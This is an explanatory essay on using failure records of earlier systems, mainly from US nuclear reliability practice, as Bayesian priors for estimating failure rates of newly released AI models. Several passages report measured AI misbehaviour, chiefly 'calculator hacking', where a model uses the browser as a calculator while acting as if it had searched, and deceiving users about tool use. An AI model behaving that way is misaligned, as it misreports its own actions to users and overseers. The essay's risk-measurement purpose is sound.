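# Past AI failure data as a prior for new frontier models

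## Failure rates, priors and changing populations

Generic failure data are counts of failures pooled over many similar systems, together with a measure of how much those systems were used. When a system has no failure record of its own yet, risk analysts use these data to estimate how often it will fail. This practice is part of probabilistic risk assessment, a family of methods for quantifying the likelihood and severity of accidents. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) describes how the methods rose to prominence in aerospace during the Apollo program and later spread to nuclear power and chemical manufacturing. In one of the paper's examples, an analyst draws a diagram of a power grid's generators, transformers and breakers, finds a failure rate for each, and combines the rates into a figure for the whole grid.

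Similarly, a developer about to release a new AI model has no data on that model in deployment (real use by its customers), but it may have years of failure data from its earlier models. It could use those data to set the starting estimate for the new model. This usually works for a pump or a breaker, because next year's pump is much like last year's. But AI developers replace their models within months, and a release (one deployed version of a model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2) can differ from its predecessor in its capabilities, its uses, and its safeguards, which are the measures that stop or limit harmful output or action. Often all of these change together.

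### Failures over exposure

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure over which they were counted. Exposure can be measured in hours of running or in demands, which are the occasions when a system has to act. A pump's failures to start are counted per demand, while its breakdowns after starting are counted per hour of running. For a chatbot, it is natural to count each response as one demand.

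OpenAI has published failure rates for its models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Another model read the last response in each conversation and labeled it for 20 categories of misbehavior, including sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. One category, "calculator hacking", covers using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000.

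A failure rate depends on the unit of exposure, such as a response or a job. A coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands on its own, can make hundreds of tool calls in one job. If each call independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, a job of 300 calls has about a 3 percent chance of at least one call going wrong. An analyst who pools rates per response with rates per job therefore gets a figure that is accurate for neither.

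Dividing failures by exposure is enough to estimate a failure rate when there is plenty of data, but the estimate is unreliable when there is little. No failures in 50 responses gives a rate of zero, which nobody should believe. On release day the ratio is zero over zero, so the analyst needs another source for the first estimate.

### Gamma and beta priors

That source is the prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate that the analyst writes down before seeing data from the new system. The standard choice for rates is the gamma distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/β. The parameters can conveniently be read as imaginary data, with α as the number of equivalent failures and β as the equivalent exposure over which they occurred.

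The reading is exact, and it is easy to see why. Write λ for the unknown rate. The gamma prior gives each value of λ a density proportional to λ^(α−1) · e^(−βλ). If failures strike independently at rate λ, the probability of seeing k of them in an exposure of n is proportional to λ^k · e^(−nλ). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, and the product is proportional to λ^(α+k−1) · e^(−(β+n)λ). This is another gamma distribution, with k added to α and n added to β. The estimate after seeing the data, called the posterior mean, is therefore

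(α + k) / (β + n).

Suppose a developer's earlier models support a prior with α = 2 and β = 10,000, so the starting estimate is 2 failures in 10,000 responses. If the new model then gives 10,000 responses without a failure, k = 0 and n = 10,000, and the estimate falls to 2/20,000, or 1 in 10,000. The estimate halves because n equals β and there were no new failures.

A prior with α = 200 and β = 1,000,000 has the same mean as one with α = 2 and β = 10,000, which is 2 in 10,000. But after the same 10,000 responses without a failure, its estimate is 200/1,010,000, or 1.98 in 10,000, so the developer has learned almost nothing. The two priors differ in weight, which is the amount of evidence a prior is worth, stated as an equivalent number of observed failures. The weights here are 2 and 200. Weight also determines the spread of the distribution, because the standard deviation of a gamma distribution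 is its mean divided by the square root of α. That is 71 percent of the mean at a weight of 2 and 7 percent at a weight of 200. An analyst who pools a long history therefore makes one claim about the failure rate and another about how certain that rate is. Much of the disagreement over AI failure data is about the second claim.

The usual prior for failures per demand is the beta distribution, whose name is unrelated to the parameter β. Its parameters count equivalent failures and equivalent successes, so a prior with 2 failures and 9,998 successes represents 10,000 equivalent demands. The earlier formula and worked case are unchanged if β means the total of equivalent failures and successes.

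Nuclear regulators have long used priors in this form. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Eide, Wierman and colleagues, 2007) gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission beta distributions for failures on demand and gamma distributions for rates, which the commission uses in its standard risk models of American plants. Such a prior can contain very little evidence. For a large loss-of-coolant accident (a big leak of the water that cools the core) at a boiling water reactor, Idaho National Laboratory (2007) gives a gamma prior with α = 0.470 and β = 69,320 years of reactor operation. The mean is 6.78 in a million per year, but the 5th and 95th percentiles are about 0.02 and 27 in a million, a factor of 1,400 apart.

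If that prior were updated with a thousand further reactor-years without such an accident, the estimate would fall by about 1 percent. One accident in those thousand years would triple it. The effects differ so much because the prior is equivalent to having observed a great many reactor-years but less than half a failure. A developer worried about rare and severe failures would probably hold a prior of this shape.

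An analyst with no relevant history can use the Jeffreys prior, a standard noninformative prior. For failures per demand, it adds half a failure and one demand to the record, which gives an estimated rate of (k + ½)/(n + 1). Williams and colleagues apply this correction to their misbehavior counts so that a category with no failures does not get a rate of zero. No failures in 100,000 conversations becomes a rate of about 0.5 in 100,000. On release day, however, n = 0 and the formula gives a failure rate of one half, which is far too high for almost any failure a developer would track. Generic data is attractive in practice because a prior that uses no past data is useless until the new system has run for a while.

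Empirical Bayes uses past data to set the weight of the prior. The analyst takes the failure records of many units, say forty pumps, and fits the prior to the spread between them. The fitted prior is narrow and gets a lot of weight if the pumps differ by no more than chance would produce, but it is wide and gets little weight if some fail ten times as often as others. Kelly and Atwood, in guidance for nuclear safety analysts, caution that the population mean this method produces can be very sensitive to the mathematical form that the analyst assumes for the prior. A developer with only four or five past releases would have trouble telling a good form from a bad one.

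### What pooling assumes

Pooling assumes exchangeability, which means that before seeing any data from the new unit, the analyst has no reason to treat it differently from the old ones. Shuffling the labels on the pumps would not change the analyst's expectations.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than a single failure rate shared by all units. Exchangeable pumps may have very different failure rates, and the fitted prior can be as wide as those differences require. But the analyst must not know which pumps are worse. Once the analyst learns that the new pump comes from a factory with a poor record, the pooled prior no longer reflects what the analyst believes about that pump, however good the statistics behind it.

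The exchangeability assumption can fail because the units differ in some known way. The rates that Williams and colleagues report come from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts, coding-agent traffic, API traffic, and any conversation with a file attached, and they caution that their rates best represent the traffic that remained. A company that wants a prior for a coding agent therefore has good reason to think its case is different. The usual remedy is to sort units into groups whose members are plausibly exchangeable, such as chat models and coding agents. This works where the groups are large enough, but every split leaves fewer failures per group to estimate from.

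Drift is harder to deal with, because pooling discards the order of the records, which carries information when a population is nonstationary (its failure rate changes over time). If three successive releases, each with 10,000 recorded responses, failed 4 times, 2 times and once, the pooled estimate is 7 failures in 30,000 responses, or 2.3 in 10,000. If the halving continues, the next release will fail at 0.5 in 10,000, and the pooled estimate will be almost five times too high. The prior also adjusts slowly to new data because it has a weight of 7 failures, and a longer history would make the analyst more confident without making the estimate more accurate. After 10,000 responses from the new release without a failure, the estimate would still be 1.75 in 10,000, more than three times the true rate.

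In this example the pooled prior errs on the safe side. If the sequence were reversed, so that failures doubled with each release, the prior would be too low by a factor of more than three when the developer was deciding whether to ship. Analysts of American reactors limit the years of data they pool. The 2020 update of Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* used only the most recent 15 years because plant performance had kept improving. There is no general reason to expect AI failure rates to all move in one direction, since better refusal training should lower some and new abilities may raise others.

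The shortest possible window is a single release. Williams and colleagues call this the previous-rate baseline, which forecasts that each kind of failure will occur exactly as often as it did with the preceding model. It is a sensible point estimate to compare other methods with. Taken literally as a prior, it would have unlimited weight, because it excludes any possibility that the new model's failure rates will differ.

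Pooling also fails when a new kind of failure appears, because the old records contain no count of it. Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1. A developer that had checked 100,000 conversations with an earlier model and found none would, with the Jeffreys correction, have estimated the rate at 0.5 in 100,000, about one seventieth of the rate that GPT-5.4 later reached. Even that estimate assumes the developer had thought to look for calculator hacking, and usually there would have been no such category to count. Neither a narrower window nor better grouping helps, because the missing information was never in the data. The old data can also lack a relevant denominator. A model that gains the ability to send network requests meets demands that its predecessors never faced, so none of their exposure applies.

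Wisakanto and colleagues consider this normal for advanced AI. They say such a system has a "time-varying failure surface" because it can itself discover and exploit previously unknown ways of failing. An analyst therefore cannot calculate the chance of failure from a fixed list of parts and their failure rates. How much this reduces the value of past failure data has to be measured. Most of the failures that OpenAI tracked across its GPT-5 releases were of familiar kinds, and Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new form of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic over that period. With one new form in four releases, the old categories are still useful, but a developer should not rely on them alone.

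A developer can answer this question in broadly five ways. The first, which follows nuclear practice, is to pool the failures of recent systems, move the data window forward as new records arrive, and run a statistical trend test to check whether the failure rate changed within the window. The second is to keep older releases in the pool but discount their failures and their exposure, more steeply the older they are. The third, a skeptic's approach, is to judge each new model afresh. Wisakanto and colleagues lean this way, although their framework still admits evidence from earlier deployments of comparable systems. The fourth is to carry the old evidence over under a no-worse-than assumption, which states how confident the developer is that the new model fails no more often than the old one. Conservative Bayesian inference then finds the worst conclusion that any prior consistent with the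 developer's stated beliefs would allow. The fifth is to reuse the old conversations instead of the old failure rates. In deployment simulation, the method Williams and colleagues use, the new model answers real conversations recorded with its predecessor, and the developer counts the failures before release.

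## The case for pooling recent data: nuclear practice

American reactor equipment fails less often than it did in the 1980s, and analysts have kept pooling its failure records as the rate fell. They can do so because pooling works with a changing failure rate, provided the rate changes slowly enough for the last few years to resemble the next few and those years include enough failures to estimate it.

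The practice began with much worse data than it has now. Eide and colleagues describe the early attempts in NUREG/CR-6928, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 compilation. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 took component failure data from 29 sources in many industries, some of it from before 1960. Its analysts chose distributions wide enough to cover the spread between the sources and rounded each median to one or three times a power of ten. In the early 1980s, Idaho National Laboratory counted failures from plants' event reports to the regulator, but it had to estimate how many times components had been called on to operate from the number of components and the usual interval between tests. Regulators still found these crude priors more useful than having none.

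### How the data window moved

The 2007 compilation typically used data from 1998–2002. Before then, the commission's risk models used component data that typically described performance around 1990, and for some components in the 1970s and early 1980s, when equipment failed more often. Performance was roughly constant from 1998 to 2002, so the commission's staff used those years as the current baseline.

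The first two updates kept the 1998 start and added years at the end, giving windows of 1998–2010 and 1998–2015. The 2020 update (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) was the first to move the start, and used 2006–2020. When the start is fixed, the average record in the window gets older with each update. Its age rose from two and a half years in the first edition to nine in the 2015 update, and would have reached eleven and a half in the 2020 update if the start had stayed at 1998. Moving the start reduced it to seven and a half.

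Idaho National Laboratory cites both improved plant performance and comments from the industry as reasons for the move. Plant owners stood to benefit, since dropping the worse years lowers the estimated risk of their plants, but the failure counts support their position. Ma and colleagues say they aimed to reflect the most recent performance while keeping enough data.

Analysts needed longer windows for many initiating events, which are upsets that force a reactor to shut down, such as losing power from the grid. The fleet has thousands of valves but only about a hundred reactors, so events counted per reactor are scarce. Some of these windows therefore started as early as 1988 in the 2007 edition. No window was long enough for large pipe breaks, so their frequencies came from expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' estimates.

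The choice of data window sometimes depends on the statistical model as well. Ma (2022), in *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Analysis and Trend Summary*, reports that data from 2006–2020 on the time it takes to restore grid power did not fit the lognormal distribution analysts had been using, so they went back to 1997–2020, which did fit. This choice is awkward because a poor fit in recent data could itself be a sign that restoration times had changed.

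### Baseline periods and trend tests

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Industry Trends Program monitors initiating events for changes. For each kind of event, the staff chooses a baseline period over which the frequency was roughly constant. The commission's 2007 compilation uses these periods for most initiating events. The starting year depends on how often the event occurs and whether its frequency shows a trend. A common event with a clear decline gets a short, recent baseline, while a rare event gets a long one because a short period would include almost no occurrences.

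The staff then compares each new year with a prediction limit, the highest count that chance would plausibly produce if the baseline still held. If the baseline predicts three events a year, seven or more would occur by chance in only about 3 percent of years. A limit of six would therefore be reasonable, and a seventh event would prompt the staff to look for a cause. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes this as a way to catch problems before they become long-term trends, and reports that no indicator exceeded its limit in fiscal year 2009. The commission's *Baseline Risk Index for Initiating Events* (2007) adds an industry-wide indicator that combines the risks from the separate events.

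Slower changes need a different test. Idaho National Laboratory updates its studies of initiating events every year and its component studies every other year. Ma (2023), in *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, examines motor-operated valves. Ma first estimates a failure probability for each year, using a prior worth at most half a failure, and then fits a trend line to the latest ten years. The usual fitting method assumes that every year's estimate is equally noisy, which is false for failure counts, so Ma reweights the years. Ma then tests whether the slope of the line is zero by calculating a p-value, the probability of a slope at least this steep if the true rate had not changed. Ma calls a trend statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05 and extremely significant if it is below 0.001.

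Valves that receive no more than 20 demands a year failed to open or close 28 times in 2013 and 7 times in 2022, while the number of demands hardly changed (36,776 and 36,427). The fitted line over those ten years falls by about 16 percent a year. The trend has a p-value of 0.0001, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the decline.

However, the test does not correct the pooled estimate. Ma plots yearly figures against the value from the 2020 update to show how well that value still holds. The update's value is 6.4 failures per 10,000 demands, and Ma's estimate for 2022 is 2.0. The pooled figure is conservative, but it is more than three times the 2022 estimate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission revises these averages only every four or five years. According to its *Reactor Operational Experience Results and Databases*, it planned the next revision for around 2026, with data through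 2025.

A test that finds no trend is weaker evidence than one that finds a trend. Suppose a component failed five times in ten years and its true rate halved midway. The expected counts are then about 3.3 in the first five years and 1.7 in the second, a difference too small for any test to distinguish from chance. Analysts therefore have to rely more on the assumption of a stable rate when failures are rarer.

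Trends can also stop. With data through 2020, Ma reported that emergency power systems were becoming less likely to fail to start. Ma (2025), in *System Study*, used data through 2024 and updated plant models, and found no significant trend in that measure over the latest ten years. An analyst who had projected the earlier decline would have predicted too few failures. This favors pooling over extrapolation, because a pooled average lags behind a trend but does not extend it past its end.

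### Ageing and improvement in one average

The failure rate of the low-demand valves has fallen, even though valves wear as they age. Ma finds that the most common group of causes of failure is internal to the valve and includes ageing and worn parts. Human causes, mainly maintenance and operating procedures, come second for failures to open or close. The fleet's average failure rate reflects both the wear on old valves and the effects of replacement and better maintenance. Ma's counts include valves installed during the period and valves since removed.

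These effects can cancel. If wear raises each valve's failure rate by 3 percent a year and better maintenance lowers it by 3 percent, the fleet's rate stays flat and a trend test shows no trend. An analyst can therefore pool the data even if every unit is changing, as long as the mix of old and new units, and of good and bad maintenance, stays about the same.

But the average is then a poor guide to a particular valve. If a plant stops replacing its valves, their failure rate will diverge from the fleet's, and the fleet's record will not show it until that plant's failures accumulate. An average can also conceal groups with opposite trends. Between 2011 and 2020, the diesel generators that serve high-pressure core spray, an emergency cooling system, became more likely to fail to start, while those in the main emergency power systems became less likely to. Ma found both trends significant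 at the 0.05 level. An analyst who pooled all the diesels would have seen a smaller change, or none.

The frequency and severity of failures can also move in opposite directions. Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* found that power losses at operating reactors became less frequent between 2011 and 2020 (p = 0.001), but that outages were getting longer (p = 0.019). A reactor's risk depends on both, because its diesel generators must run until grid power returns.

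A developer could see a flat failure rate for similar reasons, if better safeguards offset the new ways of failing that come with new abilities. This would be less reassuring than a flat rate for valves, where the fleet's average is steady because there are thousands of valves of different ages and no single replacement matters much. A flat rate across two model releases may only mean that two large changes happened to offset each other once.

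### A prior worth two and a half failures

The 2020 update shows how to pool a long record without overstating certainty. Ma and colleagues counted 190 failures to open in 593,626 demands on 7,120 motor-operated valves from 2006 to 2020, or 3.2 per 10,000 demands. If every plant had the same failure rate, the prior could have the weight of all 190 failures, and its 5th and 95th percentiles would lie within about 12 percent of the mean.

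The plants differ, however, so the analysts used empirical Bayes to fit the prior to the variation among them. The result is a beta distribution with α = 2.48 and β = 7,220, where β counts equivalent successes. Its mean is 3.4 per 10,000, close to the raw rate, but its 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.8 and 7.6 per 10,000, a factor of about ten apart. Although the record contains 190 failures, the prior carries the weight of only about 2.5. This answers much of the worry that a long history makes an analyst overconfident, because more years of data do not narrow the prior if the plants continue to differ.

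Even this light prior affects a reactor's estimate for most of the plant's operating life. Over the fifteen years, each valve averaged 5.6 demands a year. With about a hundred reactors in the fleet, one reactor's valves receive roughly 400 demands a year, so the reactor needs about 18 years to match the 7,220 demands in the prior. One year without a failure lowers the reactor's estimate by about 5 percent, and one failure raises it by a third. A busy chatbot can receive 7,220 requests in a very short time, so for a common failure the prior matters mainly before release. For a rare and severe failure, it could matter for as long as the model is in use.

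One weakness of the fitted prior is that its width comes from differences between plants, which contain no information about how the whole fleet changes over time. If every plant's failure rate halved, the percentage spread between plants would stay the same. For valves failing to open or close, the prior runs from 1.4 to 14 per 10,000, which covers the 2022 estimate of 2.0. The method doesn't guarantee this, because an industry of nearly identical plants would get a narrow prior however fast they were all changing.

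The weight can also depend on whether the empirical Bayes fit succeeds. If the fit gives no result, or gives an implausibly wide distribution, Ma and colleagues use the pooled industry counts with the Jeffreys correction, which adds half a failure. For example, they estimated two failure rates from the same 165,942 demands on 1,755 air-operated valves (opened by compressed air). For failures to close, the fit worked, and 27 failures gave a prior weight of 0.638. For failures to open, they used the pooled counts, and 50 failures gave a weight of 50.5, about eighty times as large.

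### How long the window should be

A longer window contains more failures, so chance affects the estimate less, but it also includes older failures from when the population's failure rate was different. The best window length balances these two sources of error, and a short derivation shows what that length depends on.

Suppose the failure rate changes by a fraction g each year and the population has n failures a year. The average over a window of T years describes the middle of the window, T/2 years before its end. It therefore misses the current rate by a fraction of about gT/2. The window contains about nT failures. If they occur independently, the variance of the count equals its mean, so the squared relative error from chance is 1/(nT). The total squared error is about

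(gT/2)² + 1/(nT).

Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives g²T/2 = 1/(nT²), so the error is least when

T³ = 2/(n g²).

Substituting this back gives a typical error of about 1.09 × (g/n)^(1/3), so the best achievable accuracy depends only on the ratio of the drift to the number of failures a year. Because of the cube root, halving the error takes eight times as many failures a year or one eighth of the drift.

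For most of their record, motor-operated valves had a slowly changing failure rate and well-counted failures. In Ma's counts, low-demand valves failed to open or close 9.7 times per 10,000 demands in 1998–2002 and 7.6 times in 2011–2015, a decline of about 2 percent a year. With g = 0.02 and about 30 failures a year, the best window is five and a half years and the typical error is about 10 percent. A fifteen-year window is nearly three times too long, but its error is still only about 16 percent, so nuclear analysts don't need to choose the window precisely.

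A fifteen-year window suits rarer failures better. Main steam isolation valves, which shut off the steam leaving the reactor, failed to open or close 24 times in the fifteen years covered by the 2020 update, or 1.6 times a year. If their failure rate also drifts by 2 percent a year, the best window is 14.6 years, with a typical error of about 25 percent. Using the same window for all components is therefore a compromise that favors those with few failures.

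For a hypothetical population that has one failure a year and whose failure rate changes by half each year, the formula gives a best window of two years, with a typical error of 87 percent. A one-year window gives 103 percent and a three-year window 95 percent. Ignoring the data and estimating zero would give an error of 100 percent. The approximation is rough when the drift is this fast, but no window would give a useful estimate. With the same drift and a thousand failures a year, a window of about ten weeks would give an error of about 9 percent, so fast drift alone does not rule out a useful estimate.

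The rate of drift can change. After 2015, the valves' failure rate fell much faster than 2 percent a year. The table uses Ma's yearly counts for low-demand valves to compare data windows that an analyst could have chosen at the end of 2020 with the following two years.

| Years pooled | Failures | Demands | Failures per 10,000 demands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1998–2020 | 674 | 886,000 | 7.6 |
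| 2006–2020 | 366 | 553,000 | 6.6 |
| 2016–2020 | 70 | 183,000 | 3.8 |
| 2018–2020 | 29 | 110,000 | 2.6 |
| 2020 only | 8 | 37,000 | 2.2 |
| Outcome, 2021–2022 | 12 | 73,000 | 1.6 |

Moving the start from 1998 to 2006 helped only a little. The shortest windows came closest to the outcome, as the formula predicts. With a drift of 16 percent a year and about 16 failures a year, the best window is under two years. The outcome is based on only 12 failures, so it is uncertain by about 30 percent, but that is far too little to explain the error in the fifteen-year figure. An analyst could have used the trend test to estimate g and then chosen a shorter window for these valves. The analyst could also have kept the older years but given them less weight.

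For AI models, the formula's most doubtful assumption is that change is gradual. The fleet has never replaced all 7,120 of its valves on one day, so last year's record always describes mostly the same equipment as this year's. When a developer replaces a model, the failure rate can change at once for all the traffic that moves to the new release. Even a short window then contains only records from before the change. Pooling recent releases can still work if the failure rate changes little from one release to the next, but that has to be measured.

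### Why the updates dropped a deliberately wide prior

An analyst who doubts that old data apply to a new unit can keep the mean of the pooled record and widen the distribution around it. For some components, the 2007 compilation did this with a "simplified constrained noninformative distribution", which takes its mean from the data but has the weight of only about half a failure. With that weight, the 95th percentile of a gamma distribution is nearly a thousand times the 5th. Ma and colleagues explain that the width was intentional, because it made the results more useful as priors for updating with a plant's own data. Once a plant has had a few failures of its own, they outweigh the prior.

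The analysts stopped using the wide prior in the updates because its very wide distributions made the results of the commission's own risk models too uncertain. These models combine the failure rates of many components into a core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the reactor core. The main purpose of the data is to support these models, so the analysts switched to the pooled counts plus half a failure.

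If an accident requires two backup valves to fail, a wide prior on their failure rate raises both the estimated risk of the accident and the uncertainty of that estimate, even though the estimate for each valve stays the same. Suppose both valves have the same unknown failure rate, described by a gamma distribution with mean m and weight α. If the valves fail independently once the rate is known, the chance that both fail is the average of the squared rate, which is m² × (1 + 1/α). This is 2 percent more than m² with a weight of 50.5, and three times m² with a weight of 0.5.

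The switch has a drawback for the other users of the data. Ma's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* notes that the industry widely uses these averages as generic inputs to models of individual plants. If a plant's air-operated valves are unusually bad, its own data would have to outweigh a prior equivalent to fifty failures. Ma and colleagues caution that anyone who updates these distributions with plant data should check that the prior and the data are consistent, and O'Reilly's *Appendix B Generic Failure Data* repeats the passage.

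A developer would face the same conflict, because a prior wide enough to adjust quickly to data from a new model could make a combined risk estimate too uncertain to act on. The nuclear analysts could choose the narrow prior with some confidence because they had good reason to think next year's valves would behave much like this year's. Without that reason, a narrow prior would make the estimate look more certain than the evidence justifies.

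### Conditions for pooling

The practice works well partly because of how the industry collects its data. Plants report equipment failures to a database run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, and must report many unplanned shutdowns to the regulator. Ma and colleagues describe how staff at Idaho National Laboratory then review the failure records, recode most of them, and correct or remove suspect counts of demands and running hours. The staff take as much care with these counts, which are the denominators of the failure rates, as with the failures. The counts matter because use changes too. Ma found that demands per reactor-year on low-demand valves rose significantly over the same decade in which the valves' failure rate fell. Without the demand counts, an analyst could not have separated a change in use from a change in reliability. AI developers seldom publish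 comparable counts of use.

Even good failure records may come from conditions unlike those of real use. Plants discover most valve failures during tests, and a valve may behave differently in a test than in an emergency. An earlier study pooled tests with real demands for relief valves, which open to release excess pressure. The 2020 update used only real demands because they better represent how the valves perform in place. An AI developer that pools failures from evaluations and deployment would have the same reason to separate them, but would then have fewer failures to count.

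Pooled data can also be out of date. In November 2021, Ma and colleagues published an average of data through December 2020, and the commission's models were to use it for about five years. That delay is harmless for a valve whose failure rate falls by 2 percent a year. An AI developer on the same schedule would replace every model in the pool before finishing the estimate.

Pooling also requires a list of failures to count. In 2007 Eide and colleagues built theirs from the commission's existing risk models, which gave 51 types of component and 171 pairings of a component type with a way it can fail. Later updates added pairings required for the risk models. The list for a valve can be nearly complete, because a valve can fail in a limited number of ways and engineers have watched valves for decades. An AI developer's list is less settled, as the appearance of calculator hacking showed.

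## The case for giving older data less weight

A data window counts each old failure in full or not at all. Statisticians who reuse past clinical trials often keep all the old data and count each old observation as a fraction of a new one. This suits a developer with too few past releases to discard any. The fraction is hard to choose because it depends on how much failure rates change between releases. If they change a lot, even an enormous record of old failures should count as only one or two new ones.

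### The power prior

Ibrahim and Chen introduced the power prior in 2000. The analyst raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1 and uses the result as the prior. The old data are ignored at a = 0 and count in full at a = 1. For k failures in an exposure of n, this turns the likelihood λ^k · e^(−nλ) into λ^(ak) · e^(−anλ), which multiplies both the failure count and the exposure by a.

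Suppose the developer gives the oldest of the three releases a power of 1/8, the middle one 1/4 and the newest 1/2. They failed 4 times, 2 times and once, each in 10,000 responses, so each contributes half a failure, and together they contribute 8,750 responses. The prior is 1.5 failures in 8,750 responses, or 1.7 per 10,000, compared with 2.3 from simple pooling. The prior's weight changes more, falling from 7 failures to 1.5. If the next release gave 10,000 responses without a failure, the estimate would be 0.8 per 10,000, compared with 1.75 from the pooled prior. The lower estimate is closer to 0.5, which would be the true rate if failures had kept halving.

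The original power prior applies one discount to one old data set. *hdbayes* (2025) describes an R package that lets the analyst set a separate discount for each of several old data sets, as in this example. If all three releases had been given the same discount, the estimate would have stayed at 2.3 per 10,000 and only its weight would have changed.

A fixed schedule such as "half weight per release" works badly for large records. Half of 1,000 failures is still 500, and a prior with that weight has a standard deviation of only 4.5 percent of its mean, which is more certainty than most developers could have about a new model's failure rate.

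Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a discount that avoids this. Reznik scores a prior by the probability it gives to the new data that actually arrive. The best power for a record of N observations is

a = d / (2ND + d),

where d is the number of unknown parameters and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per observation, a measure of how different the old and new populations are. The borrowed amount is aN, which can never exceed d/(2D) however large N becomes.

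For a single failure rate, d = 1. If the rate has fallen from 2 to 1 in 10,000, D is about 0.000039 per response and the cap is about 13,000 responses, which would contain 2.6 failures at the old rate. A record of a million responses with 200 failures should therefore be given a power of 0.013. If the rate had fallen by only 10 percent, the capped sample would contain 93 failures. The smaller caps are approximate, because Reznik's general derivation assumes that the borrowed sample is large.

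The formula requires D, which nobody knows before the new model has run. Reznik argues that a rough value is enough, since using twice the best power does little harm. Larger errors do more harm when the power is too high than when it is too low. By Reznik's formula, a power ten times too high typically lowers the probability given to the actual data by a factor of about 28, compared with a factor of 2 for a power ten times too low. A developer who is unsure is therefore safer discounting too heavily than too lightly.

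Reznik also proves that discounting a whole record beats using a smaller part of it at full weight. The proof assumes that all the old observations differ from the new ones in the same way, so it doesn't show that discounting beats a data window. A window's cut-off date removes the oldest records, which are likely to be the least relevant. Comparing the two methods fairly requires a model of how the failure rate changes over time.

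### Credibility when the risk shifts

Insurers have long had a version of this problem. To set a premium, an actuary combines a client's own claims record with the average for similar clients, and calls the share given to the client's record its credibility. In Bühlmann's classic formula the credibility is Z = n/(n + K), where n is the size of the record and K is larger when clients differ less from one another. The gamma prior gives the same result, because its posterior mean can be rewritten as

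(α + k)/(β + n) = Z · (k/n) + (1 − Z) · (α/β), with Z = n/(n + β).

Reznik points out that the best power is a credibility weight of this kind.

Bühlmann's formula treats every year of the record alike. Howard Mahler and other actuaries have studied clients whose risk shifts over time, for whom the best weight on a year falls as the year recedes. A simple model of drift shows how fast. Suppose the logarithm of the failure rate takes an independent random step at each release, with standard deviation s, and that each release has about k recorded failures. Chance then adds a variance of about 1/k to each observed log rate. With a long history, the best weight w on the newest release satisfies

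w² / (1 − w) = k · s²,

and each earlier release gets 1 − w times the weight of the one after it.

If the rate typically moves by about 10 percent per release (s = 0.1) and each release has 100 failures, the best weights for the three newest releases are 62, 24 and 9 percent. If s is 0.5 instead, the newest release gets 96 percent. With s = 0.1 and only four failures per release, chance variation in the counts causes more error than drift does, so older releases keep more weight. The three newest get 18, 15 and 12 percent, and the tenth-newest still gets 3 percent.

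Declining weights are only slightly more accurate than a well-chosen window. With s = 0.1 and 100 failures per release, the best window covers two releases and has a typical error of 13.2 percent, while the best declining weights have a typical error of 12.7 percent. A stronger reason to model drift is that it determines how much weight the whole prior should have. A window sets that weight to the full count of failures inside it, with no reduction for drift.

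### The ceiling that drift sets

Suppose a developer had unlimited data on an old release and knew its failure rate exactly. After m further releases, the log rate has moved by the sum of m independent steps, which has variance m·s². If the steps are normally distributed, the new rate is lognormal, and its variance divided by its squared mean is exp(m·s²) − 1. For a gamma prior with weight α, the same ratio is 1/α. Setting the two equal gives the largest weight the old data can deserve:

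α = 1 / (exp(m·s²) − 1).

The table gives this ceiling in equivalent failures. The immediate predecessor is one release back.

| Step size s | Typical change per release | One release back | Two back | Four back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | factor of 1.1 | 99.5 | 49.5 | 24.5 |
| 0.5 | factor of 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 1 | factor of 2.7 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

A record of k failures is worth 1/((1 + 1/k)·exp(m·s²) − 1) failures. When steps are small, a predecessor's record can be worth a hundred failures, and counting more of them is useful. With s = 0.5, 30 failures from the predecessor are worth 3.1 and a million are worth only 3.5, so beyond 30 the developer would learn more from measuring the drift than from counting more old failures.

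Reznik's cap comes from a different argument, but for small changes it is close to the drift ceiling. The cap is 93 failures when the rate has fallen by 10 percent, and the drift ceiling is 99.5 when the typical step is 10 percent.

Old data is useful even when the ceiling is low. At s = 1, the predecessor's data counts as only 0.58 of a failure, about the same as the half failure in the Jeffreys prior. But the drift model gives a 90 percent probability that the new rate is within a factor of about five of the old one, whereas the Jeffreys prior gives no usable estimate on release day.

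Drift also raises the expected failure rate, even if rises and falls are equally likely. A doubling adds more failures than a halving removes, so drift over m releases multiplies the mean by exp(m·s²/2). One release raises the mean by 13 percent at s = 0.5 and by 65 percent at s = 1. A power prior with a single discount leaves the mean unchanged, so it understates the failures a developer should expect.

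The model's most doubtful assumption is the normal distribution, which gives large jumps almost no probability. At s = 0.5, a tenfold change in one release would have a probability of about 4 in a million. A release that adds web browsing or changes how refusals work could easily cause a change that large. The developer therefore needs a prior that allows for the possibility that the old record is irrelevant.

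### When new data contradict the old

Schmidli and colleagues proposed such a prior for clinical trials. It is a mixture of two distributions, one built from past trials and one deliberately vague. As *Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial* (2019) explains, the analyst sets the starting weights, and Bayes' rule then changes them according to how similar the new data are to the old. A more skeptical analyst gives the vague part more starting weight. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) treats the two parts as competing models, one for borrowing the old data and one for ignoring them.

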